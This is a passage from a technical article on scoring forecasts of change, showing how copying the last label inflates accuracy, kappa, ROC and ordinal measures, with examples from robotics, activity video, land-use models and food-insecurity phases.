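*When to Switch* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores the timing of changes in more detail, for robot-control models that plan a batch of actions at once and carry it out without new observations. Errors in these plans cluster where the robot switches from one part of a job to the next, such as from approaching an object to grasping it. The researchers therefore added a part to the network and trained it to score how likely each step of the plan is to be a transition.

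They tested these scores on 300 new simulated demonstrations, with plans of 10, 15 and 20 steps. Each step lasts a tenth of a second.

| What they scored | Tolerance | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the plan contain a transition? (accuracy) | none | 79.5% | 79.6% | 77.0% |
| Is the highest-scoring step near a transition? | 1 step | 68.2% | 58.5% | 50.6% |
| | 3 steps | 81.0% | 69.8% | 65.1% |
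| Precision of all predicted transitions | 1 step | 84.2% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| | 3 steps | 93.1% | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| Recall of all transitions | 1 step | 54.8% | 52.2% | 50.0% |
| | 3 steps | 60.5% | 58.6% | 58.1% |

Longer plans hardly affect how well the model predicts that a transition will occur, but they make it much worse at predicting when. The timing scores cover only plans that contain a transition and use a single predicted step, so they are not comparable with the recall figures, which cover every transition in a plan.

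A wider tolerance raises the model's score, but it also raises the score expected from random guessing. Yu and colleagues calculate that a random guess has a 28%, 19% and 15% chance of landing within one step of a transition for the three plan lengths. The same calculation for three steps, assuming one transition at a random point in the plan, gives 58%, 41% and 32%. For ten-step plans, scoring 81.0% within three steps is therefore a smaller improvement on chance than scoring 68.2% within one step.

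Comparing recall at two tolerances also helps explain why the model misses transitions. For 20-step plans, recall rises only from 50.0% to 58.1% with the wider window, so the model predicted no transition near most of the ones it missed. If it had predicted most of them slightly too early or late, recall would have risen sharply.

The true transition times are uncertain. The researchers estimated them with an algorithm that looks for abrupt changes in the robot's movements, then checked the results against the simulator's record of when it switched targets. Of the algorithm's transitions, 82% were within three steps of a recorded switch, and 70% of the recorded switches were within three steps of one of the algorithm's transitions. For transitions placed at random, the figures were 30% and 28%. The random figures are this high because an episode of about 115 steps has 4.5 recorded switches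 on average, and the seven-step windows around them cover over a quarter of it.

That check did not pair predicted changes with real ones one to one, so two predictions beside a single real change would both count as correct, and one prediction between two real changes could count as finding both.

A tolerance window should be no wider than the timing error a user can accept. To test how much timing mattered to the robot, the researchers shifted the predicted transition times in 20-step plans and measured how often it completed its tasks. It succeeded 33.0% of the time with the original predictions, 30.2% when they came one step early, 30.7% when they came one step late, and 31.8% when the timing information was removed. A one-step tolerance would therefore count these errors as correct, even though they were at least as harmful as having no timing forecast. The gap between the shifted and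 the missing predictions is small, though, and even without a shift, success rates ranged from 32.9% to 33.8% across three training runs.

The robot's gripper provides a cleaner test because it opens or closes at a definite step. Yu and colleagues compared their model with an ordinary fine-tuned one on the new demonstrations, using 20-step plans in which the gripper should switch exactly once.

| Gripper switches | Ordinary model | Model with transition timing |
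|---|---|---|
| At the exact step | 50.6% | 53.8% |
| Within 1 step | 86.9% | 91.5% |
| Within 3 steps | 93.7% | 95.9% |
| Missed | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Average timing error, in steps | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| False switches, in plans with none due | 0.6% | 0.7% |

The new model missed fewer switches without predicting noticeably more false ones. Its average timing error was statistically indistinguishable from the ordinary model's, but that average covers only the switches each model predicted, so reporting it alone would have hidden the drop in misses.

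### Early alarms, late alarms and long episodes

A window that extends equally before and after a change treats early and late alarms alike, which is seldom what a user wants. *CHASM* (Khamesi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes online change detection as processing data as it arrives, with the goal of detecting a change as soon as possible after it occurs. An alarm before the change is a false alarm in that setting, but in forecasting it can be the most useful kind, provided the change does come.

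The lane-change study measures how useful the model's warnings are. It sets the alarm threshold so that the model raises a false alarm in at most 5% of lane-keeping recordings, then reports the share of lane changes detected at least a given time in advance. With no required lead time, this share is ordinary recall. Recall falls as the required lead time increases, and how quickly it falls shows how far in advance the model can detect lane changes.

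Identifying predicted changes by comparing each forecast with the previous one can make a persistence forecast appear to foresee them. Its forecasts change exactly one step after the label does, so a score that accepts predictions one step late would credit it with every change except perhaps one at the very end of the series. The formulas in the first table avoid this by comparing each forecast with the last observed label, which a persistence forecast always matches.

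Counting each month of an episode as a separate event can also make persistence look better at foreseeing changes than it is. Suppose a district is in a food emergency for six months and then recovers. Its label changes at the start and the end, and stays the same for the five months between. Persistence misses both changes but gets those five months right, so if the analyst scores each emergency month as an event, its recall is five out of six, or 83%.

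Scoring every time step also gives long episodes more weight. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026) presents a method for dividing a series into recurring states and scores it this way. The scoring starts with the state that the method assigned most often in each true segment. Steps assigned to that state count as hits, unless it was also the main state in the previous segment, in which case they count as misses. If a series had a 90-day episode and a 10-day one, a method that recognised only the long one would score about 90% by days and 50% by episodes. Scoring by days suits someone who wants to know how much of the time the assigned state was right, while scoring by episodes suits someone who has to respond to each new episode.

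### Forecasting what happens next in a kitchen

Forecasting activities in videos of people preparing food and drink shows how these measures work in practice. *Intervenable Concept Dynamics for Video Activity Forecasting* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) divides the videos into windows of 32 frames, each labelled with the current activity, such as pouring milk. Its models take five windows as input and forecast the activity in each of the next three.

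The researchers built TRACE, a model that forecasts through 128 named visual concepts, such as "filled mug", which a person can inspect and edit. They compared it with a simpler model that uses the same concepts and with two "black-box" networks that have no readable intermediate steps. They also calculated how often repeating the last observed label would be right.

| Data set | Copying, 1 window ahead | Copying, 2 ahead | Copying, 3 ahead | TRACE, 3 ahead | The four models on changed windows, 3 ahead |
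|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 91.1% | 82.6% | 75.0% | 42.9% | 15.2% to 18.2% |
| BARISTA | 80.7% | 67.9% | 62.4% | 67.4% | 21.0% to 30.7% |
| MPII Cooking 2 | 81.2% | 66.9% | 57.3% | 38.7% | 16.3% to 19.3% |

Copying the last label gets less accurate as the forecast reaches further ahead, because more activities have time to end. On Breakfast, the change rate rises from 9% one window ahead to 17% at two windows and 25% at three, almost in proportion to the distance. This is probably because the forecasts overlap. A single switch between two long activities affects one forecast made one window ahead but three made three windows ahead, so the 25% doesn't represent nearly three times as many separate switches as the 9%.

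The last column shows destination accuracy, on which a model that repeats the last label scores zero. On Breakfast, the models named the new activity in about one in six changed windows. The two black-box networks did better than TRACE on all three data sets. The gap was largest on BARISTA, where the better one reached 30.7% and TRACE reached 21.0%.

TRACE's overall score on Breakfast is 32 points below that of copying the last label. If a changed window is one whose label differs from the last observed label, the accuracy identity implies that TRACE's false-change rate, the share of windows where the activity continued but TRACE predicted a different one, is about 48%.

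The comparison with copying isn't quite fair, however, because copying starts with the correct label for the current activity, while the models have to infer it from the video. On Breakfast, TRACE identifies the current activity correctly only 51.7% of the time, so many of its false changes are probably failures to recognise what is happening now.

A fairer test compares the model with a version that receives the same video but predicts no change. Knab and colleagues trained such a version, which holds the last observed concepts fixed for all future windows. Three windows ahead, it scored 42.9% on Breakfast, 66.0% on BARISTA and 38.2% on MPII Cooking 2. The full model scored the same on Breakfast, 1.4 points higher on BARISTA and 0.5 points higher on MPII Cooking 2. Even these gains may not come entirely from forecasting change, because the full model also processes the observed windows differently.

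On BARISTA, TRACE beats copying the last label by five points. But 64.7% of the forecast windows have no labelled activity and are marked "background", so always forecasting "background" would be right 64.7% of the time. That is also better than copying and less than three points below TRACE. On the windows with a labelled activity, TRACE was right 25.5% of the time.

Knab and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE scores lower than copying the last label when forecasting one and two windows ahead. On Breakfast and MPII Cooking 2, it also scores lower at three. They argue that this doesn't make its forecasts inferior, because the model learns to predict transitions instead of preserving the previous label. Destination accuracy alone can't establish that the model predicts transitions, because a model that mistakes the current activity for another will sometimes name the next one by accident. A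 better test would compare each forecast with the label the model gives the last observed window, and calculate how often the activity really changed when the two differed.

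## Do the usual remedies for class imbalance catch a copying model?

Guides that warn against accuracy usually recommend balanced accuracy, macro-F1, Cohen's kappa, the Matthews correlation coefficient, or the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves instead. *The Role of Balanced Training and Testing Data Sets for Binary Classifiers*, for example, uses three of these measures on highly imbalanced test data. The measures expose a classifier that always predicts the majority class, but a model that repeats the last label scores nearly perfectly when an analyst applies them to the recorded label.

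| Measure, scored on the next level of the invented data | Always level 1 | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39.5% | 95.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.93 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0 (by convention) | 0.93 |

### Averages over the labels

Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The rule that always predicts level 1 has a recall of 1 for that level and 0 for the other three, so its balanced accuracy is 0.25. Macro-F1 also gives each label equal weight. *A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving* describes treating each label in turn as the positive class, calculating F1, and averaging the results.

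Persistence gets a label wrong only when the series has just entered it. Its recall for any label is therefore

1 − (entries into the label / occurrences of the label).

That is how copying got five of the six emergency months right in the food-crisis example, and the label's rarity doesn't affect this.

Level 4, the most severe level, occurs 101 times in the invented data. On 93 of those occasions the previous level was also 4, so persistence has a recall of 92% for level 4. The other eight are entries into level 4 from below, and persistence misses all of them. Its precision for level 4 is also misleadingly high, at 93%. It forecasts level 4 on 100 occasions, and its seven errors come when the series has just left that level.

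A recall of 92% for the top alert level does not show that a model gives any warning before an alert. To check that, the analyst has to calculate recall and precision on transitions. Recall is then the share of the eight moves into level 4 that the model forecast, and precision is the share of its forecast moves into level 4 that happened. Persistence has zero recall and undefined precision because it never forecasts a move.

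The standard measures catch copying when the rare label doesn't last. In the Ozone data, most high-ozone days are isolated, so a copying model misses most of them, and balanced accuracy would reveal this. The measures don't catch copying when the rare label persists or when the labels aren't rare.

The same problem occurs in real records. In the intensive-care study, copying scored higher on macro-F1 than the ungated network (0.87 versus 0.80), although the network correctly predicted a fifth of the changes and copying predicted none.

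### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa compares accuracy with the accuracy expected by chance:

kappa = (accuracy − expected accuracy) / (1 − expected accuracy).

To get the expected accuracy, the analyst multiplies the share of forecasts naming each label by the share of outcomes with that label, then adds up the products. *A framework of map comparison methods to evaluate geosimulation models* (Hagen-Zanker and Martens, 2008) gives the example of two maps, each 80% forest and 20% desert. If the forest and desert were scattered at random, the maps would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the area. The paper also points out that Heidke introduced the same statistic for weather forecasts in 1926, decades before Cohen, so forecasters call it the Heidke skill score.

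For persistence, accuracy is 1 − r, and the formula reduces to

kappa = 1 − r / (1 − expected accuracy).

In the invented data, the accuracy expected by chance is 0.299, so copying has a kappa of 1 − 0.05/0.701, or 0.93. The chance baseline uses how common each level is but not which level came last, so kappa counts everything copying gains from the last level as skill. On the Electricity data, where copying is right 85% of the time and independent labels would match 51% of the time, copying has a kappa of 0.69.

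Kappa also varies widely between series with the same change rate. Foody (2020), in *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient*, calculates that a two-class map with 95% accuracy can have a kappa anywhere from −0.026 to 0.900, or from no better than chance to "almost perfect" on the usual interpretation scales. A persistence forecast has 95% accuracy whenever r is 5%, and its kappa can be at either extreme. If two equally common labels alternate in long runs, the accuracy expected by chance is 0.5 and copying has a kappa of 0.900. If the rare label makes up 2.5% of cases and never occurs twice in a row, copying misses every occurrence and raises a false alarm straight after it, so kappa is −0.026.

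The Matthews coefficient is the correlation between forecast and true labels. With two labels it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and TN count the correct positive and negative forecasts, and FP and FN the wrong ones. It equals kappa when forecasts and outcomes contain each label equally often. A persistence forecast is the label series shifted by one step, so its totals hardly differ from the true ones, and the two measures come out almost the same.

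Kappa is even higher for copying than for the invented model, which captured 20 of the 50 changes. The model's accuracy of 94.5% gives a kappa of about 0.92, whichever levels are involved in the 40 cases where it predicts a change.

### Scoring change as the event

The same measures give copying no credit if the analyst uses them to score predictions of whether the level will change, rather than which level comes next, so the fault is not in their formulas.

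| Measure, scored on change or no change | Always level 1 | Persistence | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| F1 of change | 0.12 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.03 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.07 | 0 (by convention) | 0.42 |

With two outcomes, doubling balanced accuracy and subtracting one gives Peirce's measure for tornado forecasts. Persistence has a balanced accuracy of 0.50 because it gets every stable case right and every changed case wrong.

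The first column shows why this table is not enough on its own. Always naming level 1 means predicting a change whenever the last level was 2, 3 or 4. This catches 38 of the 50 changes but also predicts 562 that don't happen, and its balanced accuracy is still higher than that of copying. An analyst needs scores on the label to expose the constant rule as well as scores on change to expose the copying rule.

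### ROC area or precision-recall area?

Many models give each case a score, such as a probability of change, and leave the user to choose the threshold for an alarm. As the threshold falls, the model catches more changes and raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the capture rate against the false-change rate across all thresholds, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against the capture rate. The area under either curve summarises the model's ranking of cases without fixing a threshold. Analysts often calculate the area under the precision-recall curve as *average precision*, the mean of the precision values found by setting the threshold at each changed case's score.

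Neither ROC area nor average precision detects copying when the target is a label. For example, suppose the target is whether the next level will be 4, and the score is 1 if the last level was 4 and 0 otherwise. Copying then has a ROC area of 0.96, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and an average precision of 0.86, compared with 0.10. When the target is change, copying gives every case the same score, so it does no better than guessing. Its ROC area falls to 0.5 and its average precision falls to r, the share of cases that change, which is 0.05 here.

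Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether analysts who take change as the target should use the area under the ROC curve or the area under the precision-recall curve. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made the best-known case for precision-recall in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. They argued that ROC plots can mislead when negatives greatly outnumber positives, because readers misinterpret specificity, the share of negatives that the classifier labels negative. The invented model's false-change rate could mislead readers in this way, since it looks low even though half of the model's alarms are false.

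Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that the ROC curve isn't misleading when classes are imbalanced. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 cases, with one, nine or 99 negatives per positive, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. The ROC area of each classifier stayed the same at all three ratios, while the precision-recall area changed drastically. For one simulated classifier, the same point on the ROC curve corresponded to a precision of 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99, although the classifier was no worse at telling the two classes apart.

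*Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial from October 2026, recommends reporting the share of positives alongside average precision. In its example, average precision falls from 0.918 to 0.463 when positives drop from 50% to 5% of cases. For forecasts of change, the share of positives is r. Richardson and colleagues also tried subtracting the guessing level from the precision-recall area, dividing the area by that level, and rescaling the area between that level and one. None of these corrections removed the effect of imbalance, because its size depends on the classifier.

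McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, ask which mistakes each area penalises. Take the score of each changed case in turn as the threshold t, and write FPR(t) for the false-change rate there. They prove that

ROC area = 1 − average of FPR(t),

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − r) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all cases scoring above t].

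The second formula divides each false-change rate by how often the model would predict a change at that threshold. Few cases score above a high threshold, so the formula penalizes false changes near the top of the ranking far more than those further down.

Suppose a model ranks a stable case first and a changed case second in the invented data, and a revised model swaps them. Precision at the changed case rises from 0.5 to 1, so average precision rises by 0.5/50, or 0.01. If the swap instead happens at ranks 499 and 500 and involves the last of the 50 changed cases, average precision rises by 0.000004, about 2,500 times less. Either swap raises the ROC area by 1/47,500.

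So the choice depends on which errors matter to the user. McDermott and colleagues recommend average precision when false alarms are expensive and people will act only on the top of the list, as when chemists pick a few molecules for costly trials. For screening, where a missed case does the most harm, they recommend ROC area, because the harmful misses are positives with low scores. They also prefer ROC area for comparing models when nobody yet knows how people will use them. By that reasoning, a clinic that can review three patients a day should look at precision near the top of the ranking, while ROC area is more useful to a famine-warning office whose main concern is missing a deterioration.

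They raise a second objection, which matters when some series change more often than others. They prove that if one group has far fewer positives than another, and the scores in that smaller-rate group are accurate probabilities, the correction that raises precision-recall area most will almost always lie within the group with more positives. In simulations with 5% positives in one group and 1% in the other, choosing models by precision-recall area favoured the 5% group, and in the more realistic version the ranking within the 1% group got worse. On four real data sets, results were mixed where the groups had similar rates, but the bias grew as the rates diverged. A team that used average precision to tune a model on the intensive-care questionnaire would probably improve it on the items that change most often.

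The advice to prefer precision-recall has less support than its popularity suggests. McDermott and colleagues searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called the area under the precision-recall curve better under class imbalance. Of these, 167 gave no citation, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. Richardson and colleagues trace the claim to an aside in an article by Davis and Goadrich, who backed it with intuition instead of data.

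Later papers disagree about whether ROC area misleads under class imbalance. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) says that ROC area doesn't overestimate performance, and that precision-recall area is lower under imbalance because it measures something else. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) compared 18 measures and found that ROC area and the Matthews coefficient depended least on the share of positives and most clearly separated good models from mediocre ones. Richardson and colleagues found that the Matthews coefficient did shift with that share, so ROC area has the firmer support. But *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) says ROC area can be deceptive under severe imbalance, and *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects it for tasks that must limit the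 share of false positives among detections.

Much of this disagreement arises because scores are used for two purposes. ROC area suits comparing how well models rank changes across series with different change rates. It can't be used to decide whether to believe an alarm, which requires the precision at the chosen threshold and the change rate at which it was measured. A single ROC area pooled over many series can also be high merely because some series change more often than others, as happened in the intensive-care data. Richardson and colleagues suggest that analysts who care mainly about the top of the ranking measure only the part of the ROC curve where the false positive rate is below 0.1. That limit is loose for rare changes, since in the invented data it would still admit 95 false changes, against 50 real changes in total.

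### What land-use modellers did about it

Researchers who simulate land-use change ran into the copying problem early, because their models typically start from a real map and alter a small part of it. Hagen-Zanker and Martens write that agreement above 95% between simulated and real maps was not uncommon, and that this was always because the land had barely changed.

*Useful techniques of validation for spatially explicit land-change models* (2004) proposed comparing each model with two simple alternatives, a null model that predicts no change and a random model that spreads change evenly over the landscape. *Comparing the input, output, and validation maps for several models* (2008) applied a three-map method to the 13 applications described earlier. Comparing the starting map with the later real map shows how much the land changed, and comparing the starting map with the predicted map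 shows how much change the model predicted. The usual measures compare only the predicted map with the later real map, so they can't distinguish correctly predicted change from land that stayed the same.

From the three maps the researchers calculated the *figure of merit*:

figure of merit = hits / (hits + wrong hits + misses + false alarms).

It is the critical success index with a stricter numerator, which counts a hit only if the model predicts the correct new category. Persistence scores zero, and the invented model scores 15 / (15 + 5 + 30 + 20), or 21%, compared with 29% on the critical success index.

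The 13 applications ranked quite differently on figure of merit than on accuracy. Pontius and colleagues report that Perinet, in Madagascar, had the highest figure of merit, although its accuracy of 81% was just below the median. Twelve of the 13 had a figure of merit below 50%, meaning they had more error than correctly predicted change.

In seven applications, most of the errors came from putting change in slightly the wrong place, and they shrank when the researchers compared the maps in squares 64 times as wide as the original cells. Using larger squares allows for small errors in location, much as a tolerance window allows for small errors in timing. The data for Worcester, Massachusetts, had 30-metre cells, but the researchers knew of no one there who needed a forecast that precise. The Worcester model did beat the null model at a resolution of a few kilometres.

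The figure of merit is also hard to compare across landscapes, because it tends to be higher where more land changes. Every application that scored below 15% had less than 10% observed change, and of all the factors the researchers examined, the amount of change had the strongest relationship with predictive accuracy. This is partly arithmetic. If a model with two categories changes the right share of land, r, but picks the places at random, its expected figure of merit is about r / (2 − r). That is 2.6% when 5% of the land changes and 33% when half of it does. The invented model's score of 21% is therefore far above chance, but the same score would be below chance on a landscape where half the cells change.

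Pontius and colleagues recommend the figure of merit only when someone has to rank many model runs by one number. Otherwise they would report its four components. For instance, the invented model's 20 false alarms and 30 misses show that it predicted too little change, but its figure of merit of 21% doesn't show this. Pontius and colleagues also object to judging a model by comparing its accuracy with the null model's, because that comparison favors models that predict too little change, as the Santa Barbara simulation did.

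### Death to kappa, or a better baseline

Kappa was the standard measure in this field and in satellite mapping. In *Death to Kappa*, Pontius and Millones (2011) examined five versions of it, some of which Pontius had devised, and concluded that they were "useless, misleading and/or flawed" for the practical applications they had seen. They objected mainly to using a random map as the baseline, because agreement with one is seldom of interest. They proposed instead to split the total error into two parts. Quantity disagreement is the error from having too much of some categories and too little of others, and allocation disagreement is the rest, which comes from putting categories in the wrong places.

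These two parts are easier to interpret than kappa, but they can't expose copying either unless the calculation includes the last label as well as the forecast and the outcome. In the invented data, persistence forecasts level 1 on 400 occasions, when the true count is 395, and its counts for the other levels are off by one to three. Its quantity disagreement is 0.5% and its allocation disagreement is 4.5%, so it looks like a very good forecast.

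van Vliet (2013), in *Calibration and validation of land-use models*, brings it in through the baseline. His *Kappa Simulation* keeps the formula for kappa but works out the expected accuracy separately for each starting category. Among cases that began in a given category, the analyst multiplies the share that the model moved to each category by the share that really moved there, counting "stayed put" as one of the moves, and adds up the products. The average over all starting categories, weighted by their size, is the expected accuracy. It is what the model would score if it made the same number of each kind of change but chose the cases at random.

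Persistence predicts no changes, so its expected accuracy is the share of cases that stayed the same, 95.0% in the invented data. Its actual accuracy is also 95.0%, so its Kappa Simulation is exactly zero. If the invented model's predicted changes were assigned to cases at random, its accuracy would be about 91%. Its actual accuracy is 94.5%, which gives a Kappa Simulation between 0.35 and 0.38, depending on which levels the changes involve. This model scored slightly lower than persistence on ordinary kappa.

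A positive score means that the model chose which cases to change better than a random draw would have. A model can do this and still be no more accurate than copying, as is the case here.

A score of zero on Kappa Simulation can also mislead. The metric measures how well a model distinguishes between cases with the same last label, so any rule that always gives the same forecast after a given label scores zero. The one-line rule in the intensive-care study, which turns "new" into "acute", therefore scores zero even though it is more accurate than copying.

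*Modelling land system evolution and dynamics of terrestrial carbon stocks*, a study of a Chinese river basin, divides the score further, into one component for the amount of each transition and another for its location. Kappa Simulation counts a change predicted one cell away from the true location as a complete miss. *A fuzzy set approach to assess the predictive accuracy* (van Vliet, Hagen-Zanker and colleagues, 2013) extends it to give partial credit for near-hits, both in location and in the kind of change.

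Software has made the newer measures easy to use; the open-source mapping package GRASS, for example, prints kappa, Kappa Simulation and the figure of merit together. Habits have changed more slowly. *Death to Kappa* recommended dropping kappa and reporting the two kinds of disagreement. Pontius, Francis and Millones (2025), in *A call to interpret disagreement components during classification assessment*, checked 200 articles that cited it and found that a quarter followed both recommendations, half followed one and a quarter followed neither. *Comprehensive modelling of coastal landuse and land cover (LULC) dynamics*, a land-cover forecast published in July 2026, maps its hits, misses and false alarms, but its validation also repeats the rule of thumb that a kappa above 70% makes a model valid. Copying the last level in the invented data would exceed that threshold by 23 points.

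## What changes when the categories have an order?

The measures so far ignore any order among the categories, so when a district moves to level 4, forecasts of level 3 and level 1 count as equally wrong. On an ordered scale, such as grades of severity or phases of a food crisis, being one level out is usually a smaller mistake than being three levels out, and several measures give partial credit for the closer forecast. A model that repeats the last label also gets this credit, because most changes are only one level.

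In the invented data, 46 of the 50 changes are by one level and the other four are by two, so the average change is 1.08 levels.

### Giving credit for near misses

The simplest ordered measure is the *mean absolute error*, the average number of levels between forecast and outcome. Copying is wrong only when the label changes, and then by exactly the size of the change. Its mean absolute error is therefore

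r × average size of a change = 0.05 × 1.08 = 0.054 levels.

Another common measure is the share of forecasts within one level of the outcome. Repeating the last label scores 99.6% on this measure, because the label moves two or more levels only four times in 1,000. Other crude rules also score well, such as always forecasting level 2, which scores 89.9%.

*Quadratic weighted kappa* penalises each error by the square of its distance and compares the total with chance:

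weighted kappa = 1 − (mean squared error / mean squared error expected by chance).

Copying the last label has a mean squared error of (46 × 1 + 4 × 4) / 1,000, or 0.062. Pairing the forecasts with the outcomes at random would give 2.00, so copying's weighted kappa is 0.97. Its ordinary kappa was 0.93, so taking account of the order makes copying look better.

A version that uses the plain distance instead of the square gives copying 0.95. Statisticians use almost the same quantity for a different purpose. Nalpantidi, Karlis and Fernández (2026), in *Beyond Equidistant Assumptions*, measure how strongly an ordered series depends on its own past with

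κ(h) = Σ (f_ii(h) − f_i²) / Σ f_i(1 − f_i),

where f_i is the probability that the label is at or below level i, and f_ii(h) is the probability that it is at or below level i both now and h steps earlier. When h is 1 and the levels keep the same overall frequencies, this is exactly the plain-distance kappa of a persistence forecast. A high value for copying is therefore a fact about the series, namely that its labels persist.

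For forecasts stated as probabilities, the usual ordered measure is the *ranked probability score*:

RPS = Σ (F_k − O_k)².

Here F_k is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below level k, and O_k is 1 if it was and 0 otherwise. The sum covers every level except the highest, and lower scores are better. The score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probabilities they believe.

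Suppose the last level was 3. The transition table gives probabilities of 0.5%, 3%, 93% and 3.5% for levels 1 to 4, so F is 0.005, 0.035 and 0.965. If the level rises to 4, each O is 0 and the score is 0.005² + 0.035² + 0.965², or 0.93. If it stays at 3, the score is 0.002. A copying forecast puts all its probability on level 3, so it scores 1 if the level rises to 4 and 0 if it stays, because the ranked probability score of a definite forecast equals the number of levels it is off by.

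Over the whole data set, the ranked probability score averages 0.054 for copying the last level and 0.052 for the transition probabilities, an improvement of about 3.5%. The transition probabilities are identical for every case with the same last level, so they can't identify the districts where the level is about to change. A model that gave level 4 a 40% chance just before the rise would score 0.36 for that case. Such a warning improves the score, but cases like this have little effect on an average that also covers 950 stable cases.

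### Does the Gerrity score catch copying?

Lev Gandin and Allan Murphy proposed a stricter family of scores in 1992. Each combination of forecast and outcome earns points, and the score is the average. They required that perfect forecasts average 1, that random or constant forecasts average 0, and that a larger miss never earn more than a smaller one. The points depend on how common each level is, so a correct forecast of a rare level earns more.

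With three or more levels, many tables of points meet these conditions. Joseph Gerrity published a formula for one of them in the same year. For K levels, let p_k be the share of outcomes at or below level k, and let a_k = (1 − p_k) / p_k. If the lower of the forecast and the outcome is i and the higher is j, the points are

s(i, j) = [Σ(k < i) 1/a_k − (j − i) + Σ(k ≥ j) a_k] / (K − 1),

where k runs from 1 to K − 1. The result is easier to calculate than the formula suggests, because it equals the average of Peirce's measure over every place where the scale can be cut in two. For copying in the invented data, the three cuts give:

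| Event | Occasions copying forecast correctly | False alarms among other occasions | Peirce's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 or above | 593 of 605 | 7 of 395 | 0.962 |
| Level 3 or above | 292 of 304 | 8 of 696 | 0.949 |
| Level 4 | 93 of 101 | 7 of 899 | 0.913 |

The average is 0.94, so the Gerrity score doesn't expose copying either. It protects against forecasts that are always the same level, but copied forecasts include all four. A correct forecast of level 4 earns 3.95 points, compared with 0.69 for level 1. These extra points for rare levels don't help, because copying earns the 3.95 points on each of the 93 occasions when level 4 continues. Even when copying forecasts level 3 and the district rises to level 4, it earns 0.65 points for being close, nearly as much as for a correct level 1.

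Scoring the invented model on the same measures requires a direction and a size for each of its 40 predicted changes. Suppose each was a move of one level. Of the 20 that coincided with real changes, 15 had the correct level, two had the right direction but were one level short, and three had the wrong direction. The Gerrity score also depends on which levels the changes involve, and here the predicted changes are spread across the scale roughly as the real ones are.

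| Measure | Copying | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, in levels | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| Within one level | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.969 | 0.965 |
| Gerrity score | 0.941 | 0.937 |

Copying scores slightly better on all four metrics, but this ranking isn't guaranteed. If the model had predicted the wrong direction only once and had predicted one level too few for all four two-level changes, its quadratic weighted kappa would have been 0.971, slightly above copying's, because squaring penalizes large errors more heavily. Its mean absolute error would still have been worse than copying's.

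### Direction and size of a change

Order is more useful when the analyst uses it to split changes into rises and falls, which rarely matter equally. On a severity scale, a missed rise can leave people without help, while a missed fall may mean that help continues longer than necessary.

The invented model's forecasts divide like this:

| What the level did | Model forecast a rise | Model forecast no change | Model forecast a fall | Total |
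|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 8 | 20 | 2 | 30 |
| Stayed the same | 11 | 930 | 9 | 950 |
| Fell | 1 | 10 | 9 | 20 |

The model's overall capture rate was 40%, but that included forecasts of change in the wrong direction. It forecast a rise in only 8 of the 30 cases where the level rose, a capture rate of 27% for worsening, so someone using it to prepare for deteriorations would miss nearly three-quarters of them. It captured 9 of the 20 improvements, or 45%. It forecast a rise 20 times and was right 8 times.

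On this table, the Gerrity score treats "fall", "no change" and "rise" as three ordered categories. Copying the last label now means always forecasting "no change", and a constant forecast scores exactly zero. The model scores 0.35. As with kappa in the previous section, the same formula detects copying once the target is the change instead of the level.

Macro-F1 over the three directions needs more careful interpretation, because the easy "no change" category raises the average for both copying and the model. Copying scores 0.32, with an F1 of 0.97 for "no change" and zero for rises and falls. The model scores 0.58, although its F1 for rises is only 0.32.

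The size of a change also matters, since a two-level rise in one step leaves less time to respond. An analyst can calculate the capture rate separately for large and small changes, or compare the predicted size with the actual one. But large changes are often too rare to give reliable results. The invented data contain only two two-level rises, so one lucky forecast would raise their capture rate by 50 percentage points.

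Counting levels also assumes that the steps are equal. Nalpantidi and colleagues drop that assumption in a model of newborn sleep with four states, from awake to active sleep. The model estimates a position between 0 and 1 for each state from the data. The gaps between positions show how far apart the states are for prediction, which may differ from how much each step matters to a user. For example, the seriousness of a move from emergency to famine doesn't depend on how well a model can tell the two apart.

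Analysts sometimes report whether forecasts were too high or too low, which is not the same as the direction of change. Suppose the forecast for a district was level 3 and the outcome was level 2, so the forecast was too high. Analysts need the district's last level to tell what kind of error this was. If the last level was 3, the forecast missed an improvement. If it was 2, the forecast predicted a deterioration that didn't happen.

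### The five phases of food insecurity

Aid agencies rate acute food insecurity on a five-phase scale: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency and famine. The scale comes from the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of 16 organisations whose experts agree on a phase for each area. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government set up in 1985, uses a compatible scale but relies on its own analysts. Both publish assessments of the current phase and projections for the coming months. Governments and charities use the projections to decide where to send aid.

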